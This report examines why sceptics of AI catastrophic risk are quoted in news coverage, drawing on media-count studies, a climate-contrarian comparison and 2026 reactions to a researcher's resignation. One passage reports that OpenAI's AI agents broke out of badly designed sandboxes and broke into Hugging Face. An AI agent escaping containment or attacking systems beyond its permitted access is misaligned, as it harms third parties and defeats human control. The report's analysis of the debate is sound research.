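# Why sceptics of AI risk are quoted in public debate, and how their arguments can be judged

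## Who counts as a sceptic of AI risk, and who is the contrarian

Since about 2014, scientists, company heads, philosophers and columnists have argued in public about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Some of the people who build the most capable systems say that such systems may kill everyone, while others who have spent their careers on the same technology call the fear absurd. This report is about why journalists return to certain sceptics and arguments, and how a reader with no training in the field can tell a strong dissent from a weak one. Both questions depend on words such as "sceptic" and "contrarian", which people use loosely in this debate.

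A *risk sceptic* argues publicly that concern about catastrophic harm from advanced AI is mistaken, premature or overstated. Yann LeCun is the obvious example. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. He told an interviewer that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). A *warner* argues publicly that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a thread that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (reproduced in Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

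A *contrarian* dissents from the majority of a particular group, so calling someone a contrarian requires naming the group. LeCun is a contrarian among the three Turing laureates, since Forlini describes him as the only one who is not deeply concerned. Surveys could show whether he is also a contrarian among AI researchers at large. The expert panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of 24 AI risks, so anyone who thinks all such harm is negligible is a contrarian relative to that panel.

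*False balance* means giving two positions similar space when the relevant experts are not similarly divided. The standard example is a broadcaster who misleads viewers about the state of climate science by giving five minutes to a climatologist and five to someone who denies human-caused warming. False balance is harder to identify in coverage of AI. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo ran an essay by Nate Soares, who warns of AI risk, and the next day a reply from the sceptic Paris Marx. Equal space is not enough to show false balance here, because that would also require evidence of how experts divide and agreement on which experts are relevant.

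### Five families of sceptical claims

Sceptics disagree with each other almost as much as with the warners. Their claims fall into five families, and different evidence bears on each.

| Family | The claim | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and capability | Dangerous systems are far off, or need a technology that nobody has | What current systems can do, and how fast that changes |
| Control | Keeping AI in check is an engineering problem | How safeguards hold up in tests and in use |
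| Motive | The warnings are marketing, or a bid for favourable regulation | What speakers gain or lose if the public believes them |
| Priority | Talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms | Whether attention to one really reduces attention to the other |
| Method | Probabilities of catastrophe are guesses | How forecasters reach their numbers, and how past numbers fared |

Sceptical claims about timing and capability range from flat denial to disagreement about pace. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot decide to wipe out humanity because they have no mind, no memory and no ability to reason. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is advancing rapidly and that machines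 could in principle reproduce any human ability, and disputes only the speed and scale expected by those who warn of AI risk. A news story could quote both writers as sceptics, though Williams explicitly rejects the kind of dismissal found in the TechCentral.ie column. Flat denial is also much easier to refute, because one working counterexample is enough, whereas a claim about pace can remain defensible through years of rapid progress.

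LeCun's position on control has been steady for years. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes him arguing that a robot would destroy everything on its way to fetch coffee only if its makers were talented enough to build it and careless enough to leave out obvious safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained the agents. The two statements are somewhat in tension, because the newer one comes close to describing the brilliant but careless engineers that the older one treats as implausible. LeCun may still be right that control is an engineering problem, but that does not mean engineers will solve it in time.

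Sceptics disagree about what motivates warnings of AI risk. Marx gives a commercial motive in the title of *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, whose second half reads "So It Can Fill Its Pockets". The writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise calls the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, partly because its core theory is vague and partly out of opportunism. LeCun also thinks that many people in AI safety have an agenda, but he traces it to effective altruism, a philosophical movement much occupied with AI risk. He calls the executives' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is hard to reconcile with Marx's view that the warnings help sell AI.

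The argument from priority doesn't depend on any view about extinction, though sceptics usually give one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, said he saw no existential threat and no evidence for one. He pointed instead to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, justice and job interviews. Someone could agree with him about those systems and still think extinction is a real danger. Priority counts as an argument against people who warn of extinction only if public attention is scarce and they are using it up.

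Some sceptics object to how the risk is estimated. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes AI researchers who put the chance of near-term extinction under 10%, over 10% or above 50%, and objects that nobody has a framework for assigning such figures. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes a similar complaint about missing quantifiable evidence in a panel for the magazine WIRED, which Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises. If the complaint is right, an estimate near zero is as unjustified as one of 10%. Khlaaf is a sceptic about only some AI catastrophes, since she fears catastrophic failures if operators put AI models in charge of nuclear systems.

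One person may hold some of these claims and reject others, so readers learn little from a headline that calls someone an AI sceptic, even if it is accurate. Gary Marcus, a writer and long-standing critic of the AI industry, is an example. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2030. He argues that machines are not trying to take over and are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes that they eventually will be. Even if machines had both the motive and the superintelligence, he has never seen anyone who warns of extinction explain with any sophistication how these would lead to the death of every human being. He also makes an argument from priority, that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Yet he writes that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, including a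 dangerous concentration of power in the companies that build it. He also rejects the cruder claims about people's motives, because he thinks that at least some people in those companies believe what they say.

### Two catalogues by critics of scepticism

The best-known longer lists of sceptical arguments come from critics of those arguments. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted about three dozen objections under six headings: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) covers the subject at greater length and arranges the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", with headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". Both lists present the objections as errors from the outset and explain why they are wrong.

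They remain useful as lists of objections, provided that readers judge the objections for themselves. Yampolskiy's handling of consensus shows why. He defines AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and compares it with denial of climate change. But when he reaches the objection that most AI researchers are not worried, he replies that this misstates their views and would be irrelevant even if true, since nobody votes on scientific facts. That reply is inconsistent with a definition of denial that relies on consensus. Elsewhere he ties the consensus to the AI safety community, which people presumably join in large part because they already take the risk seriously, so a sceptic is a contrarian there almost by definition.

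The earlier catalogue is also out of date in one respect. In 2021 Yampolskiy expected the industry to deny the danger, as tobacco companies had done, because researchers' and executives' livelihoods depended on unobstructed development. By 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about extinction, and Marx was using the same conflict of interest to explain why they would exaggerate the danger. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are more careful, declining to say whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda and suggesting that readers ask that question about both sides.

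### How the contrarian role changed hands

In 2009, people who warned about AI risk were the dissenters, at least judging by an expert panel on AI's long-term dangers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, had set up the panel. In the summary that Yampolskiy quotes, its members were sceptical of the "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" and of any large-scale loss of control.

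Then famous people took up the warning. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) follows their public statements from 2014 to 2018 and traces the effect on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", people with undeniable standing in their own fields but questionable knowledge of AI. People who did know AI were largely absent from the debate. In one small example, the chair of the UK Parliament's Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into AI and robotics by quoting the entrepreneur Elon Musk on "summoning the demon", according to the committee's minutes. In another, after a House of Lords committee judged in 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", the reply in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* began with the names of Stephen Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates. But celebrities'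 influence seems to have had limits, since the Lords committee had discussed superintelligent machines and still chose to concentrate on more mundane risks.

Galanos's picture of outsiders needs some qualification. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, was one of Hawking's co-authors on a much-noticed warning in *The Independent* in May 2014, according to a University of Nottingham blog. The outsiders also did not invent the premise that machines might match people. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists found that they strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs to arrive within the century.

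The change came in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed it. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos attributes much of the change in the field's view of itself to Hinton's new role as a commentator on existential risk. A year after the statement, the University of Oxford (2024) announced a call for action by 25 academics, including Hinton and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Dawn Song. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was also a co-author, so prestigious outsiders were still involved. The sceptics were now the ones answering their own colleagues. In a magazine article reposted by The Living Library, LeCun called the doom talk "preposterously ridiculous" and Aidan Gomez, head of the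 AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time".

When the contrarian role reversed, so did the standard complaint about people who warn of AI risk. Galanos objected that they were too far removed from AI to know what they were talking about. The summary of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) makes the opposite charge, that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Either objection may be fair in a given case, but a critic who uses both leaves nobody who could give a credible warning.

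### Three kinds of expertise

Much of this dispute over credentials comes from treating AI expertise as one thing. People who build AI systems know how training works and what the next model may be able to do. Those who study safety know how systems come to behave in ways their makers didn't intend and how safeguards fail. Forecasters and social scientists study how well anyone predicts such things, how fast technologies spread, and how governments, armies and markets respond. Asserting or denying a claim such as "AI will kill everyone by 2030" draws on all three kinds of knowledge.

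Each camp accuses the other of speaking outside its expertise. Yampolskiy compares AI researchers who pronounce on safety to an expert on cement who pronounces on where to put the emergency exits. Marcus says there is less reason to believe staff at the leading companies about how the world works than about technology, and complains that warners imagine a war between humans and machines without knowing anything about war. Neither man applies his test consistently. By Yampolskiy's test, Coxon is as much a "wrong expert" as LeCun, because he worked not on safety but on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. LeCun is an authority on the design of AI systems, but by Marcus's test that does not make him one on whether companies under commercial pressure will install the safeguards he considers easy.

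### Two opposed complaints

Each side thinks the other gets too much attention. Yampolskiy complains that audiences in the AI safety debate weigh the opinions of professional atheists, web developers and psychologists, which no one would do in a discussion of cancer. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* says that public discussion of AI rarely focuses on existential threats. This is a slightly different complaint, because reporters who ignore extinction may be writing about jobs or bias and quoting no risk sceptic at all. Marcus, on the other side, describes those who warn of AI risk as "fabulous at getting publicity", citing two bestselling books, an open letter calling for a pause and Coxon's thread. He calls Coxon the media darling of the moment.

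Some people complain that sceptics of AI risk get more coverage than their case deserves, and others that they get less. Researchers can count who appears in the news and how often, and record how each person is described. But neither side states its standard for how much coverage a case deserves. If coverage should reflect the division of opinion among experts, surveys can be used as the benchmark, though someone must first decide who counts as an expert. If it should reflect the quality of the arguments, a lone dissenter with a good argument may deserve more than a proportional share. Both complaints could also be true, of different outlets or at different times.

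## Counts of who is quoted in news about AI

In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen, Schulz and colleagues at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford counted how often British and American news outlets mentioned leading AI academics, to see whether journalists turn to the researchers whom other researchers cite most. They searched Google Scholar for people who had a university email address and described their field as AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks, and took the 150 most cited in each country. They left out Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but died in 1954, and later dropped one British scholar for lack of reliable data. Then they searched 34 British and 80 American outlets, from 1980 to September 2019, for each name alongside words related to AI.

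Ten scholars accounted for 76.9% of the mentions in the UK and ten for 70% in the US, while more than half of the scholars in each country had none. The ten most cited scholars in each country received only 7.5% of the mentions in the UK and 3.6% in the US. Only twelve people across both countries had more than 30 mentions. Nine of them had strong ties to industry, and two were philosophers.

To find out how the most-mentioned scholars differed from the rest, the team recorded each scholar's citations, years since first publication, gender, discipline, and whether a for-profit company employed them. They then fitted a negative binomial regression. A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor among people who are alike on the others, and the negative binomial type suits counts that are zero for most people and in the hundreds for a few. Poisson regression, the simplest model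 for counts, assumes that their variance, a measure of spread, equals their mean μ. The negative binomial model allows a variance of μ + μ²/θ, with θ estimated from the data, so it can fit data with a few very large counts. Its results are multipliers. A multiplier of 2 for a trait means that people with it can expect twice as many mentions as otherwise similar people without it.

Employment in industry had by far the largest multiplier, 34.6 in the UK and 20.6 in the US. Both numbers are very uncertain, since the standard errors that Brennen and colleagues report imply 95% ranges of roughly 11 to 108 for the UK and 9 to 48 for the US. Simple averages give a smaller gap. Scholars with a company job had about 8 times as many mentions each as other scholars in the UK, and about 11 times as many in the US. The advantage is large on any of these figures, but "35 times" is too imprecise to quote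 as an exact measurement.

People with longer careers also received more coverage. Each extra year since first publication was associated with 7% more expected mentions in the UK and 8% more in the US, which compounds to roughly four to five times as many over twenty years. American women had about four times the expected mentions of comparable men, but the American sample included only eight women.

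Among prominent researchers, having more citations seemed to make little difference to media coverage. The effect was not statistically significant, though in the UK it came close, with a p-value of 0.06 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Everyone on the list was already among the most cited in the country, so the study cannot show whether a leading researcher gets more coverage than an obscure one.

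It is also unclear whether a company job brings coverage. Technology companies were hiring well-known academics at the time, so fame may have led to the job, as Brennen and colleagues point out. Their data cannot show which came first, because the researchers recorded where people worked in 2019 but counted mentions going back to 1980. Some mentions may also have had little to do with expertise. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, had a university email address on his Google Scholar profile, so an ordinary business story about DeepMind could count as a mention of an academic.

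The team did not record what these people thought about risk. In 2019 LeCun held both a chair at New York University and a senior post at Facebook, a combination that went with heavy coverage. But Hinton, who later became one of the best-known warners, was then dividing his time between the University of Toronto and Google. A company job may therefore help sceptics and warners alike to get into the newspapers.

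### Who speaks in American newspapers

Two later studies cover sources of every kind, including executives, politicians and campaigners. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) describes an analysis of the *New York Times*'s AI coverage from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. *Selective Perspectives*, also by Barakat, puts the share from civil society, such as charities and campaign groups, at 6%. Among people mentioned, quoted or not, 61% were from the industry and 3.5% from civil society. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were among those the newspaper covered most.

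Neither account gives the number of articles, so it is hard to tell how much a few big stories affected the percentages. At least one article in the sample covered a court's dismissal of a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a research group. Reporters covering a story like that will naturally talk to the company, regardless of whose expertise on AI they value.

Barakat also looked at how the paper described its sources. It tended to call industry figures simply "experts", while it called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". She found that it typically presented academics and people from civil society as sceptics or contrarians, whatever the substance of their claims. Counting them as risk sceptics would be a mistake. In an example she quotes, unnamed academics and civil society groups warn that AI tools could kill jobs, spread disinformation and disrupt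 elections. They are sceptical of the industry, and some of them may well warn about catastrophe too. Counting the word "sceptic" in news stories would therefore mix people from opposite sides of the argument about extinction.

The second study, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), analysed 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, the year before ChatGPT appeared. All had AI as a central topic, and they came from the *New York Times* (60), the *Washington Post* (48) and the *Wall Street Journal* (100). Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 points, including whether it focused more on the benefits of AI or on its drawbacks, and they generally agreed closely. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. The *Journal* was the most favourable, with benefits dominating in 58% of its articles, and the *Post* was the least, at 29%.

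An article's tone varied a good deal with its sources, as the following figures from Vicsek and colleagues show. One article can fall into several of the first five rows.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from a company | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Researcher or engineer outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| Government or politician | 35 | 63% | 14% |
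| Former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Activist | 8 | 88% | 13% |
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Nobody with a stake in the product | 41 | 71% | 12% |

The last two rows matter most. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as having a stake if they were developing the system under discussion. Whether sources had a stake in this sense separated favourable articles from critical ones better than whether they worked for a company. A reporter who plans a critical article will look for critics, so the pattern does not prove that sources set the tone. Some reporters also made the criticisms themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% in the *New York Times* put the drawbacks first, against 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

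These figures measure attitudes to products, so a favourable article might be about a useful medical tool and have nothing to do with catastrophe. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared except as targets of criticism. But over half discussed the technical limits of AI, and claims that AI falls short of its promises were more common than grand predictions of its success. Scepticism about timing and capability was therefore common in these newspapers before most of their readers had met the warnings it is now used to answer.

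### Where the newspaper studies disagree

Barakat believes that industry voices lead newspapers to exaggerate what AI can do and dramatise its risks, while obscuring the harm it already causes. Vicsek and colleagues found a cautious tone, with most articles using the language of neither hype nor disappointment. The dates may explain part of the disagreement, since ChatGPT and the 2023 statement on extinction appeared between the two samples. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that a study of the *New York Times*, a Dutch newspaper and a Brazilian one also found a more critical approach than people had assumed. That study covered June 2020 to September 2023, which includes ChatGPT's first ten months.

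A better explanation is that the studies measured different things. A newspaper can quote mostly company people and still write about them sceptically, as the *New York Times* often did in 2021 and 2022. Barakat's percentages measure who is quoted, but they are weak evidence of the impression readers get. "Cautious" may also be a misleading description of the earlier coverage, since more articles stressed benefits than drawbacks.

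The studies broadly agree that company sources lead by a wide margin, although their percentages are not strictly comparable because some describe articles and others describe people. Vicsek and colleagues found at least one company source in 155 of the 208 articles they read, and an activist in only eight. Brennen and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that 33% of sources in British coverage of AI came from industry and 17% from universities.

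### Climate change as a comparison

Researchers have tried harder to count contrarians on climate change than on any other subject. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, compared how often 386 prominent contrarians and 386 prominent climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 articles from newspapers, news sites and blogs, published between 2000 and October 2016. They found that contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists, but the gap changes a great deal depending on which people and outlets are included.

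| People in each group | Outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Who appeared more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 386 | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians, by 49% |
| All 386 | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians, by 0.8% |
| 224 with research publications | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians, by 5% |
| 224 with research publications | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists, by 38% |

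(Petersen and colleagues give the third difference as 1%, but their own counts make it 5%.)

Most of the contrarians' advantage came from people who had published no climate research and from outlets outside the mainstream. Among people with research publications, professional news organisations favoured the scientists. Petersen and colleagues still regard near-parity in the mainstream as a failure of journalism, because few climate scientists shared the contrarians' views and the contrarians' research was cited much less. This is the standard charge of false balance, and it has merit for the basic facts of climate change.

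Critics objected most to how the team chose the groups. To find contrarians, the team combined speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that opposes the consensus on climate change, with a contrarian report's lead authors and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that documents climate disinformation. To find scientists, it took those with the most citations for climate research. Since the first method selects people who take part in public argument and the second selects people who publish research, one would expect the contrarians to get more press coverage even if journalists had no preference for them.

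The climate scientist Judith Curry was on the contrarian list herself. In *The latest travesty in 'consensus enforcement'*, Curry (2019) called it a category error to compare a group that included politicians and journalists with a group of scientists. If politicians count on one side, she argued, the natural comparison is with Al Gore and Greta Thunberg. UC Merced's own press release on the study, *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows*, supports her description of the list, naming a senator, a White House chief of staff and a former secretary of state among the contrarians. Curry also found Scott Denning on the list, a scientist who, she says, strongly supports the consensus and had gone to a Heartland conference to argue for it. Wood, in *Nature Communications Creates a Scientist Blacklist*, objected to the study's recommendation that journalists give these people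 less attention, which he saw as a call for censorship.

In January 2020, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) replied in an *Addendum* to the paper. They explained that 226 names came from the Heartland conferences and the related report, and 160 from DeSmog. Eight people had qualified for both groups. Some shared a surname with a much-cited scientist, and a few had made considerable contributions to climate research, but the team left all eight among the contrarians. They argued that such a small overlap could not change the main findings, which seems right.

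Petersen and colleagues clarify the 49% figure in the addendum, where they say they were not trying to measure how being a contrarian affects media visibility. They accept that, because of how they chose the groups, showing only that contrarians had more coverage and scientists more authority would be tautological. Their case rests instead on combining the two measures. The contrarians with publications averaged about 15 media articles per research paper, and the scientists about one. This answers only part of the objection, because it still compares people picked for being publicly active with people picked for an exceptional publication record. The original paper also compared the contrarians with 162 less eminent scientists, who averaged 1.7 media articles per research paper, but those scientists were also among the 386 most cited.

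Anyone who counts who is quoted about AI can make the same mistake. If a researcher chose sceptics from opinion pages and people who warn of AI risk from technical papers, the count would show sceptics getting too much coverage. The result would be reversed if the people giving warnings came from bestseller lists and the sceptics from computer science departments. Brennen and colleagues avoided this particular problem by choosing everyone by the same rule before looking at the news.

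### Why journalists return to the same people

Interviews that Brennen and colleagues held with 17 British technology journalists suggest how fame attracts more coverage. Some reporters said they take quotes from articles in other outlets and rework them for their own, a practice one tabloid reporter described as close to stealing. A single interview can therefore put a scholar in several newspapers, so that the next reporter who searches for an expert finds that name first.

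Reporters also go back to people who have already given them quick and interesting quotes, because looking for a new source takes time and may produce nothing usable. One journalist said that when a source seems plausible and speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Companies make their people easy to reach. Another journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some interviewees denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did so regularly. Being easy to reach can help both sceptics and people who warn about AI risk, because reporters will call a scholar on either side who answers the phone and can give a clear opinion in two sentences.

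Journalists' habit of looking for an opposing quote instead favours whichever side has fewer people. Suppose 90 out of 100 experts hold one view and 10 hold the other, and every article quotes one person from each side. The two sides get equal space, but each member of the minority appears, on average, nine times as often as each member of the majority. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that something like this may explain part of their result. The habit could make a few dissenters famous in any field, even if no editor agreed with them.

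There is less direct evidence that journalists habitually quote both sides than the habit's reputation suggests. Petersen and colleagues examined the full text of 2,256 climate articles from six large American and British news organisations. At each organisation except the *Wall Street Journal*, only about 7% of articles featured both a scientist and a contrarian from the study's lists. At the *Journal*, 12% did. These are minimum figures, since an article might balance a listed scientist with a contrarian who was not on the list. Still, most articles that featured a listed contrarian did not also feature a listed scientist. Outlets may also balance the two sides across separate articles, as Zeteo did when it featured Soares one day and Marx the next.

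In coverage of AI, who supplies the opposing quote also depends on the story. Journalists covering the launch of a new model might get a doubtful quote from someone who warns about AI risk or from someone who thinks the product doesn't work. If the story is about a warning of extinction, they need a risk sceptic. Sharkey filled this role in 2023, when the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with expert comment, collected reactions to the extinction statement. If warnings become more frequent, risk sceptics should get more calls, even if they have nothing new to say.

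The news value of conflict is a plausible reason for quoting sceptics, but it is the one these counts provide the least evidence about. Barakat found that the *New York Times* often cast AI stories as contests between heroes and villains, such as Anthropic against OpenAI, the United States against China, or humans against machines. A quarrel between former colleagues who shared a Turing Award fits that pattern well. However, none of these studies compared coverage of scientists who disagree dramatically with coverage of equally prominent scientists who do not.

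### Whether alarm crowds out scepticism

Some critics of AI coverage, including Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, believe that the bias runs the other way. They argue that alarm attracts more readers than reassurance, so editors favour warners and sceptics struggle to be heard. Curry's remark about Gore and Thunberg is a version of the same complaint about climate change. The incentive Weiss-Blatt describes does exist. Several of the journalists who spoke to Brennen and colleagues worked for tabloids or online-only outlets and had regular traffic targets, and under deadline they felt pressure to return to topics that had drawn readers before. But one of them said that "there's no telling what's going to work", which suggests that reporters are less sure than their critics of what readers want.

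Vicsek and colleagues studied three newspapers from before ChatGPT and found plenty of doubt about what AI could do but hardly any alarm about extinction, so such alarm was not crowding out other views there. But Weiss-Blatt's claim is mainly about coverage since 2023, when famous scientists and company heads gave the warnings, so a count from 2021 cannot refute it.

Her claim is also compatible with the suspicion that sceptics are quoted too often. Most headlines could be alarming while journalists' need for an opposing quote gave a few sceptics a regular place further down the article. Sceptics would then be right to feel that they never set the agenda, and so would people who warn about AI risk when they notice that LeCun is quoted in every article about them. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to record whether each source prompted the story or was replying to someone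 else. The outlets themselves would have to provide evidence about readers, for instance by comparing how many people opened alarming and sceptical articles that had similar prominence on the same site.

### The count that is missing

Brennen, Barakat and Vicsek, with their colleagues, sorted sources by where they worked, how often other researchers cited them, or what they stood to gain from a product. None sorted sources by their beliefs about catastrophic risk. More recent studies have other aims. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker combine human coding with software to study who has a voice in news about AI and how the news frames the subject. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) examines how the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* present the effects of generative AI, the ethical concerns it raises and who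 is responsible. No published count appears to show whether journalists quote risk sceptics more or less than their numbers or their arguments deserve, so confident claims that sceptics are over-quoted or shut out rest on impressions.

Counting who is quoted now takes much less work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* tested seven generative AI models on extracting quotes from *New York Times* and Associated Press articles, and found that they did surprisingly well. Such models could list everyone quoted about AI risk since 2023 across dozens of outlets.

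Coding people's views would be harder than finding their quotes. If an article quotes only Marcus's rejection of extinction by 2030, coders will call him a risk sceptic if they go by the article, but may hesitate if they go by his published work. A useful count would therefore have to code the claim a source makes in the article, using something like the five families of sceptical argument, separately from the person's reputation. It would also have to distinguish quotes from passing mentions, and mentions that endorse someone from those that dismiss them. Petersen and colleagues did not attempt this.

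## Sceptics in the news in September and October 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* quotes extracts in which he said the fear of extinction inside these companies was "not a marketing stunt". Two Anthropic researchers backed him within a day. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, in a post that had 37 million views by the time Marcus copied it into his newsletter. Samuel Marks added that senior employees tended to be the most worried, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

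Hours before Coxon spoke up that day, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, as Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) noted. But Coxon got the television interviews, and he talked to CNN the next evening, while Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then argued that the industry should slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, as Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reported.

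So many prominent people were raising alarms about AI that journalists looked for someone who disagreed, and two outlets said so openly. In a note above Marx's essay, Zeteo's editor-in-chief wrote that the site was publishing one essay from each side of the issue. Talking Points Memo recommended a post by Gary Marcus "just to get a range of views". Newspaper counts are only weak evidence of this habit, because they record who appeared but not why an editor wanted them.

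Other sceptics published their views without being asked, so a reporter on deadline could find a dissenting voice in minutes. Four days after the thread, Tenbarge's newsletter post *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), published on his website, the security writer Nathan Hamiel called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous".

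### Who spoke, and what they argued

Asianet Newsable quoted more sceptics in one news story than any other outlet. One was Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the Google Brain research group. He told Bloomberg TV that talk of extinction was "much more science fiction than science". He suspected that the industry was using the warnings to get publicity and influence regulation, and he wanted it to work on practical engineering problems instead. The investor Steve Eisman told CNBC that AI companies had nothing to protect them from competitors and were trying to "manufacture a crisis" that would lead to regulation.

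The same story quoted two chief executives. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, called safety an engineering problem and not a legal one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to build safe systems. Donald Trump called concerns about AI "a hoax" but gave no reason, so his claim is hard to assign to any family of arguments.

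Huang also appeared in the BBC's reporting, though he gave no interview. Several unnamed people at a Goldman Sachs conference told the BBC that he had rejected Coxon's comments as untrue, according to Business Today. These people offered no argument, and readers could not tell who employed them. The same article quoted Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, who wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change". Delangue later offered to help with Amodei's proposals, so his joke may reflect his view of Coxon more than his view of the risk.

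Philip Ball and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, commented from outside the industry. Bender's fullest statement appeared in November, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). When the interviewer asked whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, she said yes. In her view, people who promise that AI will solve everything and people who fear that it will kill everyone tell the same story, that the companies have built all-powerful machines or soon will. She calls this a fantasy that helps sell the product.

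The table lists ten of these speakers. For each one, the second column gives the label used in a prominent article, and the last column gives any information in that article about the speaker's interests.

| Speaker | Label | Families of argument | Position and possible stake | What readers learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | "AI pioneer" | Control, motive, priority | Co-founder of Coursera, which sells online courses | Coursera, as a credential |
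| Yann LeCun | AI "godfather" | Control, motive; capability in a later speech | Chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models | The company's name |
| Gary Marcus | "Highly respected" critic | Timing, priority | Newsletter writer and author | That he is a critic of AI |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia's chief executive | Control | Sells chips to AI companies | His job |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's chief executive | Control | Develops AI in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic | His job |
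| Steve Eisman | "Big Short" investor | Motive | May gain or lose from AI shares | His profit from the 2008 crash |
| Clement Delangue | Hugging Face's chief executive | None of the five | Runs the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July | His job |
| Paris Marx | Tech critic and podcast host | Motive | Has an audience for criticism of technology companies | The podcast |
| Philip Ball | Byline only | Motive, priority, method | Professional writer | His authorship |
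| Emily Bender | Linguist who coined "stochastic parrot" | Motive, capability | Professor and co-author of a book against AI hype | The book |

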